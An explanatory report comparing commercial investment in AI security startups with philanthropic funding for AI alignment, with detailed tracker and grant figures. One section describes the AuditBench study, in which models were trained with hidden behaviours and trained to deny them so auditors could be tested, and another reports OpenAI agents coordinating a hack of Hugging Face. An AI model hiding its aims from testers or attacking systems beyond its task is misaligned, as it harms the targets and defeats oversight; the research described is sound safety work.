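# Commercial AI security investment compared with philanthropic alignment funding

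## The two kinds of money and the problems they pay for

Money for making artificial intelligence (AI) safer comes from two separate sources. Investors buy shares in companies that sell security products, some of which protect AI systems while others use AI to protect other systems. A small group of wealthy donors pays for research on whether people will be able to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's. In 2025 investors put in billions of dollars and donors gave hundreds of millions.

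That picture fits 2026 much less well. Coefficient Giving is the field's largest donor. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, its head of AI grantmaking put its commitments to AI safety and security at $351 million for 2025 and expected more than $1 billion for 2026. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving and the new OpenAI Foundation will probably be the two main channels for an expected wave of giving by people who have grown rich in technology.

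Any ratio between the two sums goes out of date within months. Even a current one leaves open the harder questions of how much commercial money goes toward problems that could kill large numbers of people or end human control of AI, and whether donors should leave some of their work to the security market if it keeps growing.

### What a round buys and what a grant buys

A young company raises venture capital by selling new shares to investors for cash, in a sale called a funding round. If a security startup and its investors agree that the business is worth $40 million and the investors put in $10 million, the company is then worth $50 million on paper and the investors own a fifth of it. The cash usually has to last one to three years, after which the company raises another round, lives on its revenue, finds a buyer or closes.

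The investors want several times their money back within years. BDC, Canada's business development bank, says they aim to sell their shares at a substantial profit, usually when another company buys the startup, and care less about dividends. Since many startups fail, an investor may look for a tenfold return from the ones that succeed. On the figures above, that means selling the whole company for $500 million, or for more if later rounds have shrunk the investors' fifth. A company rarely reaches that price through research alone. It needs many paying customers, so a good part of the $10 million goes to sales, marketing, customer support and connecting the product to each large buyer's existing software, rather than to security research.

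A grant is money that a donor gives for a stated purpose without receiving shares or repayment. At Coefficient Giving, a member of staff investigates the proposal, and a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one other person. The process can be quick. The organisation approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Payment is often spread over years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their operators, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI.

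Sums like these are commitments, meaning money that a donor has approved and will often pay out over several years. Epoch's grant comes to about $23 million a year, but an annual total of commitments counts the whole $68 million at once. Annual venture totals don't measure a year's spending either, because a company may spend the money from one round over two years.

A few organisations fall between commercial and philanthropic funding. A specialist AI safety company's main business is measuring, limiting or governing the behaviour of AI systems, and it can sell shares like any other startup. Some register as public benefit corporations, a US form of for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose. Directors can weigh that purpose against profit, but investors still expect a return.

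### Guarding with AI, guarding AI, and alignment

The phrase "AI security" covers largely unrelated products, and the totals in the press often mix them. NIST, the US government's standards institute, treats securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence as separate areas of work in a preliminary draft of its guidelines on AI and cybersecurity.

AI-powered security is the second of those, ordinary cybersecurity with AI as a tool. A large company's monitoring software raises alerts about events such as a login from an unusual country or a laptop copying too many files. Most turn out to be harmless. An AI system can read each alert, compare it with past cases, discard the obvious false alarms and pass the rest to a human analyst in order of urgency. NIST lists threat detection and automated incident response among such uses. The buyer saves analysts' hours and would want the product just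 as much if the buyer used no other AI.

AI security, in the strict sense, protects AI systems and the organisations that use them from attack, leaks and misuse. Suppose a bank connects a customer-service chatbot to its account records, and a stranger's message tricks the chatbot into revealing someone else's balance. A filter can check each draft reply and block those that contain other people's data before they reach the screen. In slides for a workshop on the same guidelines, NIST (2025) grouped minimising data leakage with securing AI systems and their components. NIST also has a heading for defence against attackers who use AI, which covers products that catch AI-written phishing emails. These products are ordinary cybersecurity, even if the attack is new, because they protect an office and its staff.

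Alignment addresses a different worry, that the AI system itself may cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including those more capable than their overseers, pursue what people intend.

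Part of that research is about whether a model can hide its aims from the people who test it. This is hard to study because nobody knows what, if anything, an ordinary model is hiding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted the secrets themselves. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in 14 odd behaviours, one per copy, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

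An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Most of that gain came from the models that had learned from documents. The advantage largely vanished on models that had learned from example conversations and then gone through the tougher of the two trainings against admitting the behaviour. A planted quirk in a fairly old model is very different from an aim that a model has picked up by itself, so the result is better evidence about the tools than about the danger. Auditors can still practise on these models, because the planted behaviours are known.

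A bank has no obvious reason to pay for alignment research such as *AuditBench*, but a frontier lab does. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the eleven people behind *AuditBench* worked at Anthropic or held fellowships in its programme. Labs fund alignment research from their own budgets, so a comparison of investment in security startups with philanthropy leaves that money out.

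A security problem can also be an alignment problem when an AI system does the attacking. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which, according to Coefficient Giving, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Companies buy security products to deal with intrusions like this one, but OpenAI also had to ask why its own agents had done it, which is an alignment question.

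### What counts as a catastrophe

In this comparison, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, whether people misuse AI or AI acts on its own. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which sets out the strategy of Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), describes the dangers of extreme misuse, such as designing biological weapons or entrenching an authoritarian regime, and of humanity losing control of advanced AI agents. It also describes a third danger, change so rapid that institutions cannot keep up and military crises escalate by accident.

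Experts disagree about how likely these risks are. On loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

California's legal definition of catastrophe sets a lower threshold than the donors' language suggests. Its 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack by a runaway AI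 agent that caused more than $1 billion of damage to property would meet this test without threatening civilisation. More commercial security work therefore bears on catastrophe under the Californian definition than under one based on mass death.

The same technique can address both a customer's daily problem and a catastrophic one. The bank's filter is a classifier, a model that learns from thousands of examples of acceptable and unacceptable text and then scores each new text. When a draft reply scores too badly, the customer sees an apology instead. If the unacceptable examples were instructions for growing and spreading a pathogen, rather than account numbers and home addresses, the same technique would make it harder to build a biological weapon. Berger and Oehlsen include classifiers for harmful outputs in the research they find valuable, some of which their organisation has funded.

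The two uses differ in how much error they can tolerate. Suppose either filter misses one bad reply in a thousand, and each attempt to beat it is independent. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. (Real attackers learn from each refusal, and real providers close suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be higher or lower.) A bank can tolerate these odds because it can respond to a leak by apologising, perhaps paying a fine, and adding the case to the training examples. An epidemic can't be corrected afterwards in this way. Getting from one miss in a thousand to one in a million may cost far more than building the first version did, and the bank has little reason to pay for it.

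### Who pays for what the customer does not need

Economists would attribute the bank's indifference to an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in the price. If a lab sells access to a model and a buyer uses it to start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no dealings with either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks of general-purpose AI, and have limited incentives to invest in making society more resilient to them.

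Coefficient Giving regards the choice of cause as the most important decision a philanthropist makes. One common test for a cause is its neglectedness, or how little money and work it receives relative to its importance. Neglectedness matters because returns diminish as funding grows. If each doubling of a field's budget buys about the same amount of progress, an extra dollar does ten times as much in a field that spends $100 million as in an equally important and tractable field that spends $1 billion.

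New funding for a problem makes it less neglected, but it can also lead existing funders to give or invest less in the same work, which is called crowding out. A donor who stops funding tests for chatbot leaks because startups now sell them has probably made a good decision. But if the same donor also stops funding research on hidden aims in AI models because "AI safety" now seems to have plenty of investors, that research may end.

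Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field can spend well in a year, given its people, organisations and computing power. Money beyond that limit does little until the field has hired and trained more people, and Berger and Oehlsen describe a severe bottleneck in both talent and infrastructure. Donors face limits too, and Coefficient Giving, which is on course to almost triple its AI commitments in a single year, says its own staff's time is the main thing that keeps it from doing more.

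## How much venture money goes into AI security

Commercial investment in AI security in 2025 was about $18 billion or about $600 million, depending on which companies are counted. The larger figure, from Crunchbase, a database of companies and their funding, covers all cybersecurity startups, while the smaller covers only specialist AI safety companies. Several counts with "AI security" in their titles fall in between, and much of the money in them goes to security products that use AI.

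Nearly all the organizations that tally venture funding for AI security have something to sell. Crunchbase and PitchBook sell data, Pinpoint Search Group recruits staff for security companies, Momentum Cyber advises on mergers and fundraising, and New Market Pitch sells market reports. Several of them publish enough detail for readers to recalculate the totals, and the results do not always support the headline figures.

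### All cybersecurity startups

Investors put about $18 billion into companies that Crunchbase files under security or privacy in 2025, counting companies worldwide. They put in another $10.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding*, a July article on Crunchbase's data. These totals include every round from seed, a startup's first substantial round, through Series A, B, C and so on to growth stage. The later rounds are usually far larger.

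Those categories are wide enough to include companies that do not protect AI systems. The largest round of early 2026 in Crunchbase's data, as reported by CryptoRank, was $375 million for Cloaked, which sells privacy tools to consumers. In the spring, NinjaOne, whose software lets IT departments manage laptops and other devices, raised more than $400 million.

Other trackers report lower totals. Pinpoint Search Group's *Billions Back in Play* (2026) puts 2025 funding at $13.97 billion in 392 rounds, up 47% from $9.5 billion in 2024 but still well below the 2021 peak of $20.6 billion given in MSSP Alert's *AI, Identity Drive Surge in Cybersecurity Investments*. The Trident Radar, a newsletter, reports almost the same total for 2025, $13.8 billion, but from 1,170 deals and with growth of only 23%.

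Those two totals agree partly by luck. Pinpoint's average round is about $36 million, and the Trident Radar's is about $12 million. Pinpoint must omit hundreds of small rounds, and since its total is no lower, it must also include some large ones that the Trident Radar does not. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the cybersecurity market?* finds a much lower total for 2025, $5.44 billion in 162 deals, because it applies a stricter rule on disclosure.

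Totals also change after publication. Crunchbase first reported $4.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In July, subtracting the second quarter's $4.4 billion from its half-year total implied about $6.2 billion for the first. PitchBook's analysts Zabelin and Allaway (2026) put the first quarter at about $5 billion, with the fewest deals since 2018. The most likely reason for Crunchbase's increase is that databases learn of some rounds late. A new quarterly figure is therefore probably too low, and comparing it with a year-old one will tend to show a decline that disappears as late rounds are added.

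### Companies that use AI or secure it

According to PitchBook figures in *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (Zabelin, 2025), "AI cyber" companies accounted for 50.5% of the world's cybersecurity venture deals in 2025 up to mid-November. Zabelin describes them as companies that build AI-driven cyber tools, which is close to a definition of AI-powered security.

The same note includes interviews with seven startups, which are not a random sample but give a rough idea of the mix. ZioSec tests AI agents for weaknesses, and Hardshell AI protects sensitive datasets and the AI systems that use them. The other five mainly use AI to defend or test ordinary networks. For example, 7AI sells agents that investigate security alerts. The head of Cracken, another of the five, made the same distinction between "AI for security" and "security for AI", and said that money was flowing into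 both.

Mike Privette's three-year funding analysis put AI security of both kinds at only 9% of cybersecurity deals and 3% of the dollars. The analysis is cited by Zeltser, who maintains a catalogue of AI defense products with Sounil Yu. The years differ from PitchBook's, but that can't explain a gap between 9% and half. PitchBook seems to count any security company with AI at the core of its product, and Privette only those whose category is AI security. PitchBook's group was already hard to tell from the industry as a whole, since almost all the new early-stage companies on the 2025 Cyber 60, a list of leading security startups from Fortune (2025), focused on AI.

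PitchBook's figure of half of all deals does not imply half of Crunchbase's $18 billion, because it is a share of the number of deals, not their dollar value, and the two firms use different lists of companies.

Dollar totals for this mixed group are less reliable than they look. Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) reports that ten "agentic AI security" startups had raised $3.6 billion by late March 2026. The ten are the blog's own selection, and the total counts everything each had ever raised, so it doesn't measure funding in any single year. It includes $40 million that Saviynt, which manages employees' access rights, raised in 2018. Saviynt and Cyera, a data security company, together account for about $2.8 billion.

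The ten companies can be sorted by the one-line focus the blog gives for each. Torq, 7AI and Dropzone AI automate the handling of security alerts and have together raised $555 million. The four that plainly focus on securing or governing AI systems (Noma Security, WitnessAI, Runlayer and Helmet Security) have raised about $240 million, or 7% of the $3.6 billion. Cyera is harder to classify because companies buy its product partly to control which data their AI agents can reach.

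An earlier post on Software Strategies Blog, *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor*, is more useful because it counts a defined set of rounds, Series A, B and C from January 2024 to December 2025 in Crunchbase's data. It lists 175 "AI security" startups that raised $8.5 billion in total, $2.16 billion in 2024 and $6.34 billion in 2025. Network security is the largest category, at $1.9 billion, and includes Tailscale, which sells a replacement for the traditional company VPN. Threat detection and automated alert handling raised $1.2 billion. Identity management raised $990 million, $700 million of it in Saviynt's December 2025 round. Much of this is ordinary cybersecurity, and some of it is only loosely connected with AI.

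Momentum Cyber's *AI Security Capital Markets Report* (2026) uses its own list of companies and counts 144 financings in 2025, with quarterly figures that add up to about $2.3 billion. Its 12 sub-sectors again mix the two kinds. One covers software that runs security operations "faster with less labor", another covers defence against deepfakes and other AI-enabled attacks, and a third covers protecting models from theft and tampering.

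The blog's figures show investment nearly tripling between 2024 and 2025, while Momentum Cyber's quarterly totals add up to a fall of about a fifth, from $2.9 billion to $2.3 billion. Part of the difference comes from Saviynt's December 2025 funding round, which Momentum Cyber must have left out. Its total for the last quarter of 2025 is $534 million, less than Saviynt alone raised in that round.

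### Companies that secure AI systems themselves

Software Strategies Blog found just 13 companies within its $8.5 billion total that focus on securing AI systems, language models and the applications around them. They raised $414 million in the two years, a little under 5% of the total. Noma Security's $100 million round was about a quarter of that $414 million.

Even this group is a little too wide. The post names six of the 13, and two of those don't protect AI systems. GetReal Security detects deepfakes and other impersonation, and Jericho Security trains staff to withstand AI-powered attacks. The count also misses every seed round because it starts at Series A.

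New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts a company as a specialist only if AI safety work makes up more than 80% of its activity. It includes equity rounds of at least $300,000 with a publicly disclosed amount, and excludes grants, loans, acquisitions, general cybersecurity companies and frontier labs. By this count, specialists raised $369 million in 20 rounds in 2024, $626 million in 25 rounds in 2025, and $439 million in nine rounds in 2026 up to May.

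New Market Pitch prints the whole list, and the rows add up to those totals. The list uses the label "AI safety" broadly. Its largest recipient in 2025 and early 2026 was LMArena, which raised $250 million over two rounds and runs a platform where people compare and rate AI models. Those ratings are useful to anyone buying a model, but they are some way from a safety test. Airia, which sells companies a platform for managing their AI tools, received another $100 million from its founder in 2025. Without those two companies, the 2025 total is $426 million.

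The two narrow counts cover the same two years, but New Market Pitch finds $995 million and the blog finds $414 million. Most of the gap comes from different rules about which rounds and companies to count. Rounds labelled Series A, B or C make up $532 million of New Market Pitch's total, and removing companies that sell general evaluation tools for AI products leaves about $420 million. This nearly matches the blog's figure, but partly by coincidence, because the two lists don't include all the same companies (neither GetReal nor Jericho appears on New Market Pitch's). Still, the figures suggest that investors put roughly $200 million a year into the security and governance of AI systems at Series A to C, and that most of the remaining money counted depends on whether one includes seed rounds, rounds of no stated stage and evaluation companies.

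For 2025 alone, the counts line up as follows:

| Count | What it includes | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | Security and privacy startups worldwide, seed to growth stage | about $18 billion |
| Pinpoint Search Group | Cybersecurity vendors, 392 rounds | $13.97 billion |
| Software Strategies Blog | "AI security" startups, Series A to C only | $6.34 billion |
| Momentum Cyber | AI security in 12 sub-sectors, 144 rounds | about $2.3 billion |
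| New Market Pitch | Specialist AI safety companies, 25 rounds with public amounts | $626 million |

The 2026 total will be well above $439 million. Cybersecurity Ventures lists $113 million for Onyx on 30 July and $125 million for Zenity on 3 August. A month later HiddenLayer raised $100 million to protect AI systems while they run, including agents that write code (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). All three companies sell security for AI systems and would probably pass New Market Pitch's test. Their rounds bring the 2026 total to about $777 million by early September, not counting any smaller rounds since the spring.

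New companies are also moving toward AI security in the strict sense. The investment firm DataTribe, which sorts American cybersecurity seed deals by category, counts AI security separately from AI-run security operations. AI security made up close to a quarter of the deals in the second quarter of 2026, and all but one of those companies were securing AI agents (Help Net Security, *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands*). Its share rose to more than one in three in the third quarter, although the total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for the second quarter in a row (Zorz 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*).

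A third of seed deals still amounts to little money. As of July 2026, Crunchbase had counted $855 million in seed funding involving both AI and security, from more than 150 rounds averaging less than $6 million each. Cyera alone raised more than that total from June to September.

### How a few large rounds move every total

Whether to count Cyera as an AI security company affects the investment total more than any other choice about what to include. Cyera finds where a business keeps sensitive data and stops that data from leaking. In 2026 it announced funding of $400 million in January, $600 million in June and another $400 million in September. That $1.4 billion is more than twice what New Market Pitch counts for all specialist AI safety companies in 2025. Cyera's chief executive, Yotam Segev, told Fortune (2026), "Our business had legs before AI." Whiting (2026), in *10 Cool Companies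 That Raised Funding In September 2026*, lists Cyera under AI security but describes its product as data security.

Crunchbase's figure of $940 million for Cyera in 2025 seems to include the January round, presumably because the deal closed before the announcement, but Software Strategies Blog counts the round in 2026. Combining Crunchbase's 2025 total with Software Strategies Blog's 2026 total would therefore count $400 million twice.

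Funding is similarly concentrated in the narrower counts. In Momentum Cyber's data since 2022, 44 rounds at Series C or later accounted for $3.4 billion of about $8.5 billion, while 330 early-stage rounds accounted for $1.4 billion. In New Market Pitch's 2025 data, the average round for specialist companies was $25 million, but the median was $9 million. Venture funding is also concentrated across all industries. According to DataTribe, rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 81% of American venture dollars in the second quarter of 2026.

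Growth rates are especially sensitive to a few large rounds. New Market Pitch's total rose 70% between 2024 and 2025, but without the three largest rounds of each year it rose 43%, from $228 million to $326 million. In 2026 LMArena and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $150 million each, and WitnessAI raised $58 million. The other six rounds on the list total $81 million. The 2026 "surge" therefore depends on investors' opinion of three companies, and a tracker that didn't count LMArena as a safety company would show a much smaller one.

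New Market Pitch also reports a more than fourfold rise over the same months of 2025, from $96 million to $439 million. But its own table lists three more rounds in May 2025, totaling $118.5 million, which any comparison running through May should include. With them, the rise is about twofold.

### Acquisitions

In March 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud security startup. That is more than a year's investment in all cybersecurity startups by any of the counts above. But Alphabet was buying existing shares, so the money went to Wiz's founders, employees and investors, and none of it had to be spent on research. The trackers will count some of it later, when those people invest in new startups.

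Lakera, which protects AI applications against malicious inputs, is a smaller and clearer example. It raised $20 million in July 2024, and fourteen months later Check Point, a large security vendor, bought it for $300 million, according to Momentum Cyber. Lakera could spend the $20 million, but the $300 million went to its shareholders. Adding the two gives $320 million, sixteen times what that round gave Lakera to spend.

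Momentum Cyber reports that more than $15 billion has gone into AI security since 2022, but the financings in its breakdown by stage total only $8.5 billion. Acquisitions seem to explain part of the difference. Double counting probably explains more, because the sub-sector tallies contain 747 financings while the breakdown by stage has 498, which suggests that many companies appear under more than one sub-sector. The $8.5 billion is the figure to compare with other venture totals.

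In cybersecurity as a whole, acquisitions far exceed new investment. Software Strategies Blog, citing another Momentum Cyber publication, puts acquisitions at $96 billion across 400 deals in 2025. Far less of that money went to companies that secure AI. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* found that eight large vendors had spent over $2.0 billion in 18 months on startups that protect companies' AI systems. That is still more than the $1.43 billion in new investment that New Market Pitch counts for specialist AI safety companies between January 2024 and May 2026.

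Venture totals also miss spending at companies that have been acquired, because they count only what investors put in. Protect AI raised $60 million in August 2024 and was later bought by Palo Alto Networks, another large vendor, for a reported $500 million or so. Palo Alto now funds Protect AI's engineering from its own budget, which no venture tracker counts. In Zeltser's catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems, more than one in ten had already been acquired.

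## How much philanthropists give, and how the two totals compare

Far fewer organisations donate to AI safety than invest in security companies, and one donor gives more than all the others combined. Even so, estimates of the donors' total for 2025 range from about $220 million to $566 million, because donors publish different information, pass money to one another and approve grants that last for years.

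### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025, more than double the $168 million it committed in 2024. Both sums cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, events and shared offices that bring new people into a field). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year.

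As recently as March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. Any forecast of this year's total made before the summer is probably far too low.

Berger's letter also gives a narrower figure, for the team that funds technical AI safety, meaning research on the AI systems themselves. That team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants averaging under $800,000 each. The growth followed a public call for proposals on a set of research directions and a change in how the organisation approved proposals.

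Growth in 2026 has come from much bigger grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from this year. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. That is larger than any funding round on New Market Pitch's list of specialist AI safety companies.

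*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (TNW, 2026) reports that Redwood Research's new grant of more than $70 million over two years came less than a year after another of $36.6 million. Epoch AI's $68 million over three years is more than double what it received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four, so its yearly support is at least 2.6 times what it was. The Resolution, Redwood and Epoch grants add up to about $298 million, or nearly 30% of $1 billion. The donors' total is therefore also concentrated in a few large grants, though less so than specialist venture funding, where three rounds made up more than 80% of the money raised by May 2026.

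Coefficient Giving's public grants database lists much less than these sums. On 1 November 2026, the two funds in it that cover AI safety listed about $287 million for the year, less than the organisation says it committed in August. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) points out that the missing items include the grants to Resolution and Redwood. Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public, and its bulletin is the fullest list of donors in the field.

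Database entries can also change after publication. The 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, which suggests that Coefficient Giving re-dates or reclassifies some grants. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) tallies giving in effective altruism, the movement from which much of this philanthropy grew. It added higher figures to allow for unpublished grants after a reader noted that the database might lack as much as half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

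Even Coefficient Giving's own totals are hard to reconcile. TNW reported that Berger expected it to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about half of it to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The remaining $1 billion or so has to cover the "over $1 billion" for AI, as well as farm animal welfare and the more than $150 million already committed to biosecurity by September. The discrepancy may be only rounding, or Berger may have been counting payments while the AI figure counts commitments. Until the organisation publishes accounts for the year, the AI figure is only a forecast of what it will approve.

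### The other donors

Manifund's table has 13 rows. Its columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
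| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Six smaller funders | $22 million | $118 million |

The row for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the most uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, but the pledge has no yearly schedule, so it is of little use in an annual count. Manifund's $250 million estimate starts from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. By 1 November, the foundation had still not published a list of those grants. The foundation's definition of resilience also extends beyond model safety to defence against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, and to the effect of AI on young people.

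The same foundation's payments have lagged far behind its approvals. By late September it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports that Manifund cites. Its goal of giving $1 billion in a year refers to the agreements.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, who make the gifts themselves. The $200 million is an ambition it stated on a recruitment page and later took down. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, says it will give "up to" $100 million this year across all its causes, including animal welfare. Within AI, it concentrates on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of those systems.

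Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister organisation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some of that probably fell in 2025, a year for which Manifund's table has no Astralis figure. By August 2026 it had "mobilized" over $60 million for the year, which could include money raised as well as money given.

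The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, and its figures are the most reliable after Coefficient Giving's. It recommended $34.3 million in 88 grants in 2025. It expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63.1 million in 115 grants. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz the other $29 million. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also one of the two main funders of Coefficient Giving, so counting the table's rows overstates the number of independent fortunes funding the field.

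Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. The $20 million figure for 2026 is also a guess. The foundation ran three calls for AI safety proposals this year and had not named any winners by November.

Much of the 2026 column therefore consists of targets and upper limits. Apart from Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million, the column includes $788 million, only a small part of which appears in published grant lists. Manifund has two figures for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants to fill gaps. The bulletin lists $40 million for 2026, based on private communications, while Manifund's grants database, *Trace* (2026), lists $25 million. In the database's notes, Manifund describes such totals as best guesses for funders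 that do not report their giving. The 2025 column is much more reliable because most of its money appears in published grant lists.

### Money that appears in two rows

Adding up the rows counts some dollars twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. BlueDot now makes small grants of its own, which Manifund expects to total about $11 million in 2026. A $20,000 grant from BlueDot to help a researcher change careers may therefore be counted in both Coefficient Giving's 2025 total and BlueDot's 2026 total.

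A smaller overlap comes from gifts that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made through Manifund's website, which appear in both organisations' rows. These came to $1.75 million in 2025 and $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, is also giving about $2 million through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share the work of choosing grants.

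Manifund says that repeats like these should not change the overall picture, and the amounts are small enough to support that. The only measurable repeat within 2025 is the $1.75 million, about 0.3% of that year's total. For 2026, even if Coefficient Giving paid for everything BlueDot gave away, the three repeats would come to about $16 million, less than 1% of the total.

Longview could account for a larger overlap. If it advises a donor to give $5 million to a fund that has its own row, the table counts $10 million. Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million of other people's money across all causes in 2025. Neither organisation publishes enough to show which of its donors' gifts are also counted in other rows.

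Removing double-counted grants can also make a total too low. An earlier tally of effective altruist giving left out every GiveWell grant to which Coefficient Giving had contributed. If Coefficient Giving had paid $1 million of a $10 million grant, that method would also have removed the $9 million that came from other donors. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* instead subtracted the overlapping money from Coefficient Giving's total, with more checking by hand.

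Adding recipients' announced funding to donors' totals can also count the same money twice. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, reported commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are all already in Manifund's table, so adding the $30 million to the donors' totals would count most of it again.

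Some of the amounts also depend on future events. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced matching pledges, in which the funder promises to add to outside donations at a set rate, so a charity that finds no other donors gets nothing from the pledge. Recommendations can also shrink after publication. The fund's 2026 total fell by about $1.4 million within weeks, and the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

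### A stricter count for 2025

Manifund's $566 million total is a high estimate of funding for alignment research. It includes $409 million from Coefficient Giving, the combined 2025 grants of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks generally. Coefficient Giving's own figure for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million, which would lower the total to $508 million.

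A count limited more closely to research comes to about $222 million. It includes $157 million from Coefficient Giving's technical team, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $15 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, $6 million from Manifund and about $1 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, minus the $1.75 million counted twice.

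This count excludes Longview because it is the most likely source of large overlaps, and Macroscopic because much of its AI giving goes to subjects other than keeping AI systems under control. Including both would raise the total to about $312 million. The $220 million also includes some money for policy work, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, and the figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is an estimate. The total probably understates funding for alignment research, because some of the excluded security and fieldbuilding grants pay for the people who do the research.

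### Funds that mix public, company and donor money

Governments, companies and philanthropic donors jointly fund some alignment research through the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme created by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its public backers include British research agencies and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, and its corporate backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contribute, so part of the £27 million probably also appears in Manifund's table.

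The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible.

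OpenAI is paying £5.6 million of the total, about a fifth. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the figure as $7.5 million, which implies that the whole fund is worth about $36 million. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of projects the institute could fund but not influence which ones it chose. The money is more like a grant than an investment, because it pays outsiders for research that OpenAI does not direct and cannot sell. Counting the entire fund as philanthropy in 2025 would raise the philanthropic total from Coefficient Giving's $351 million to about $387 million.

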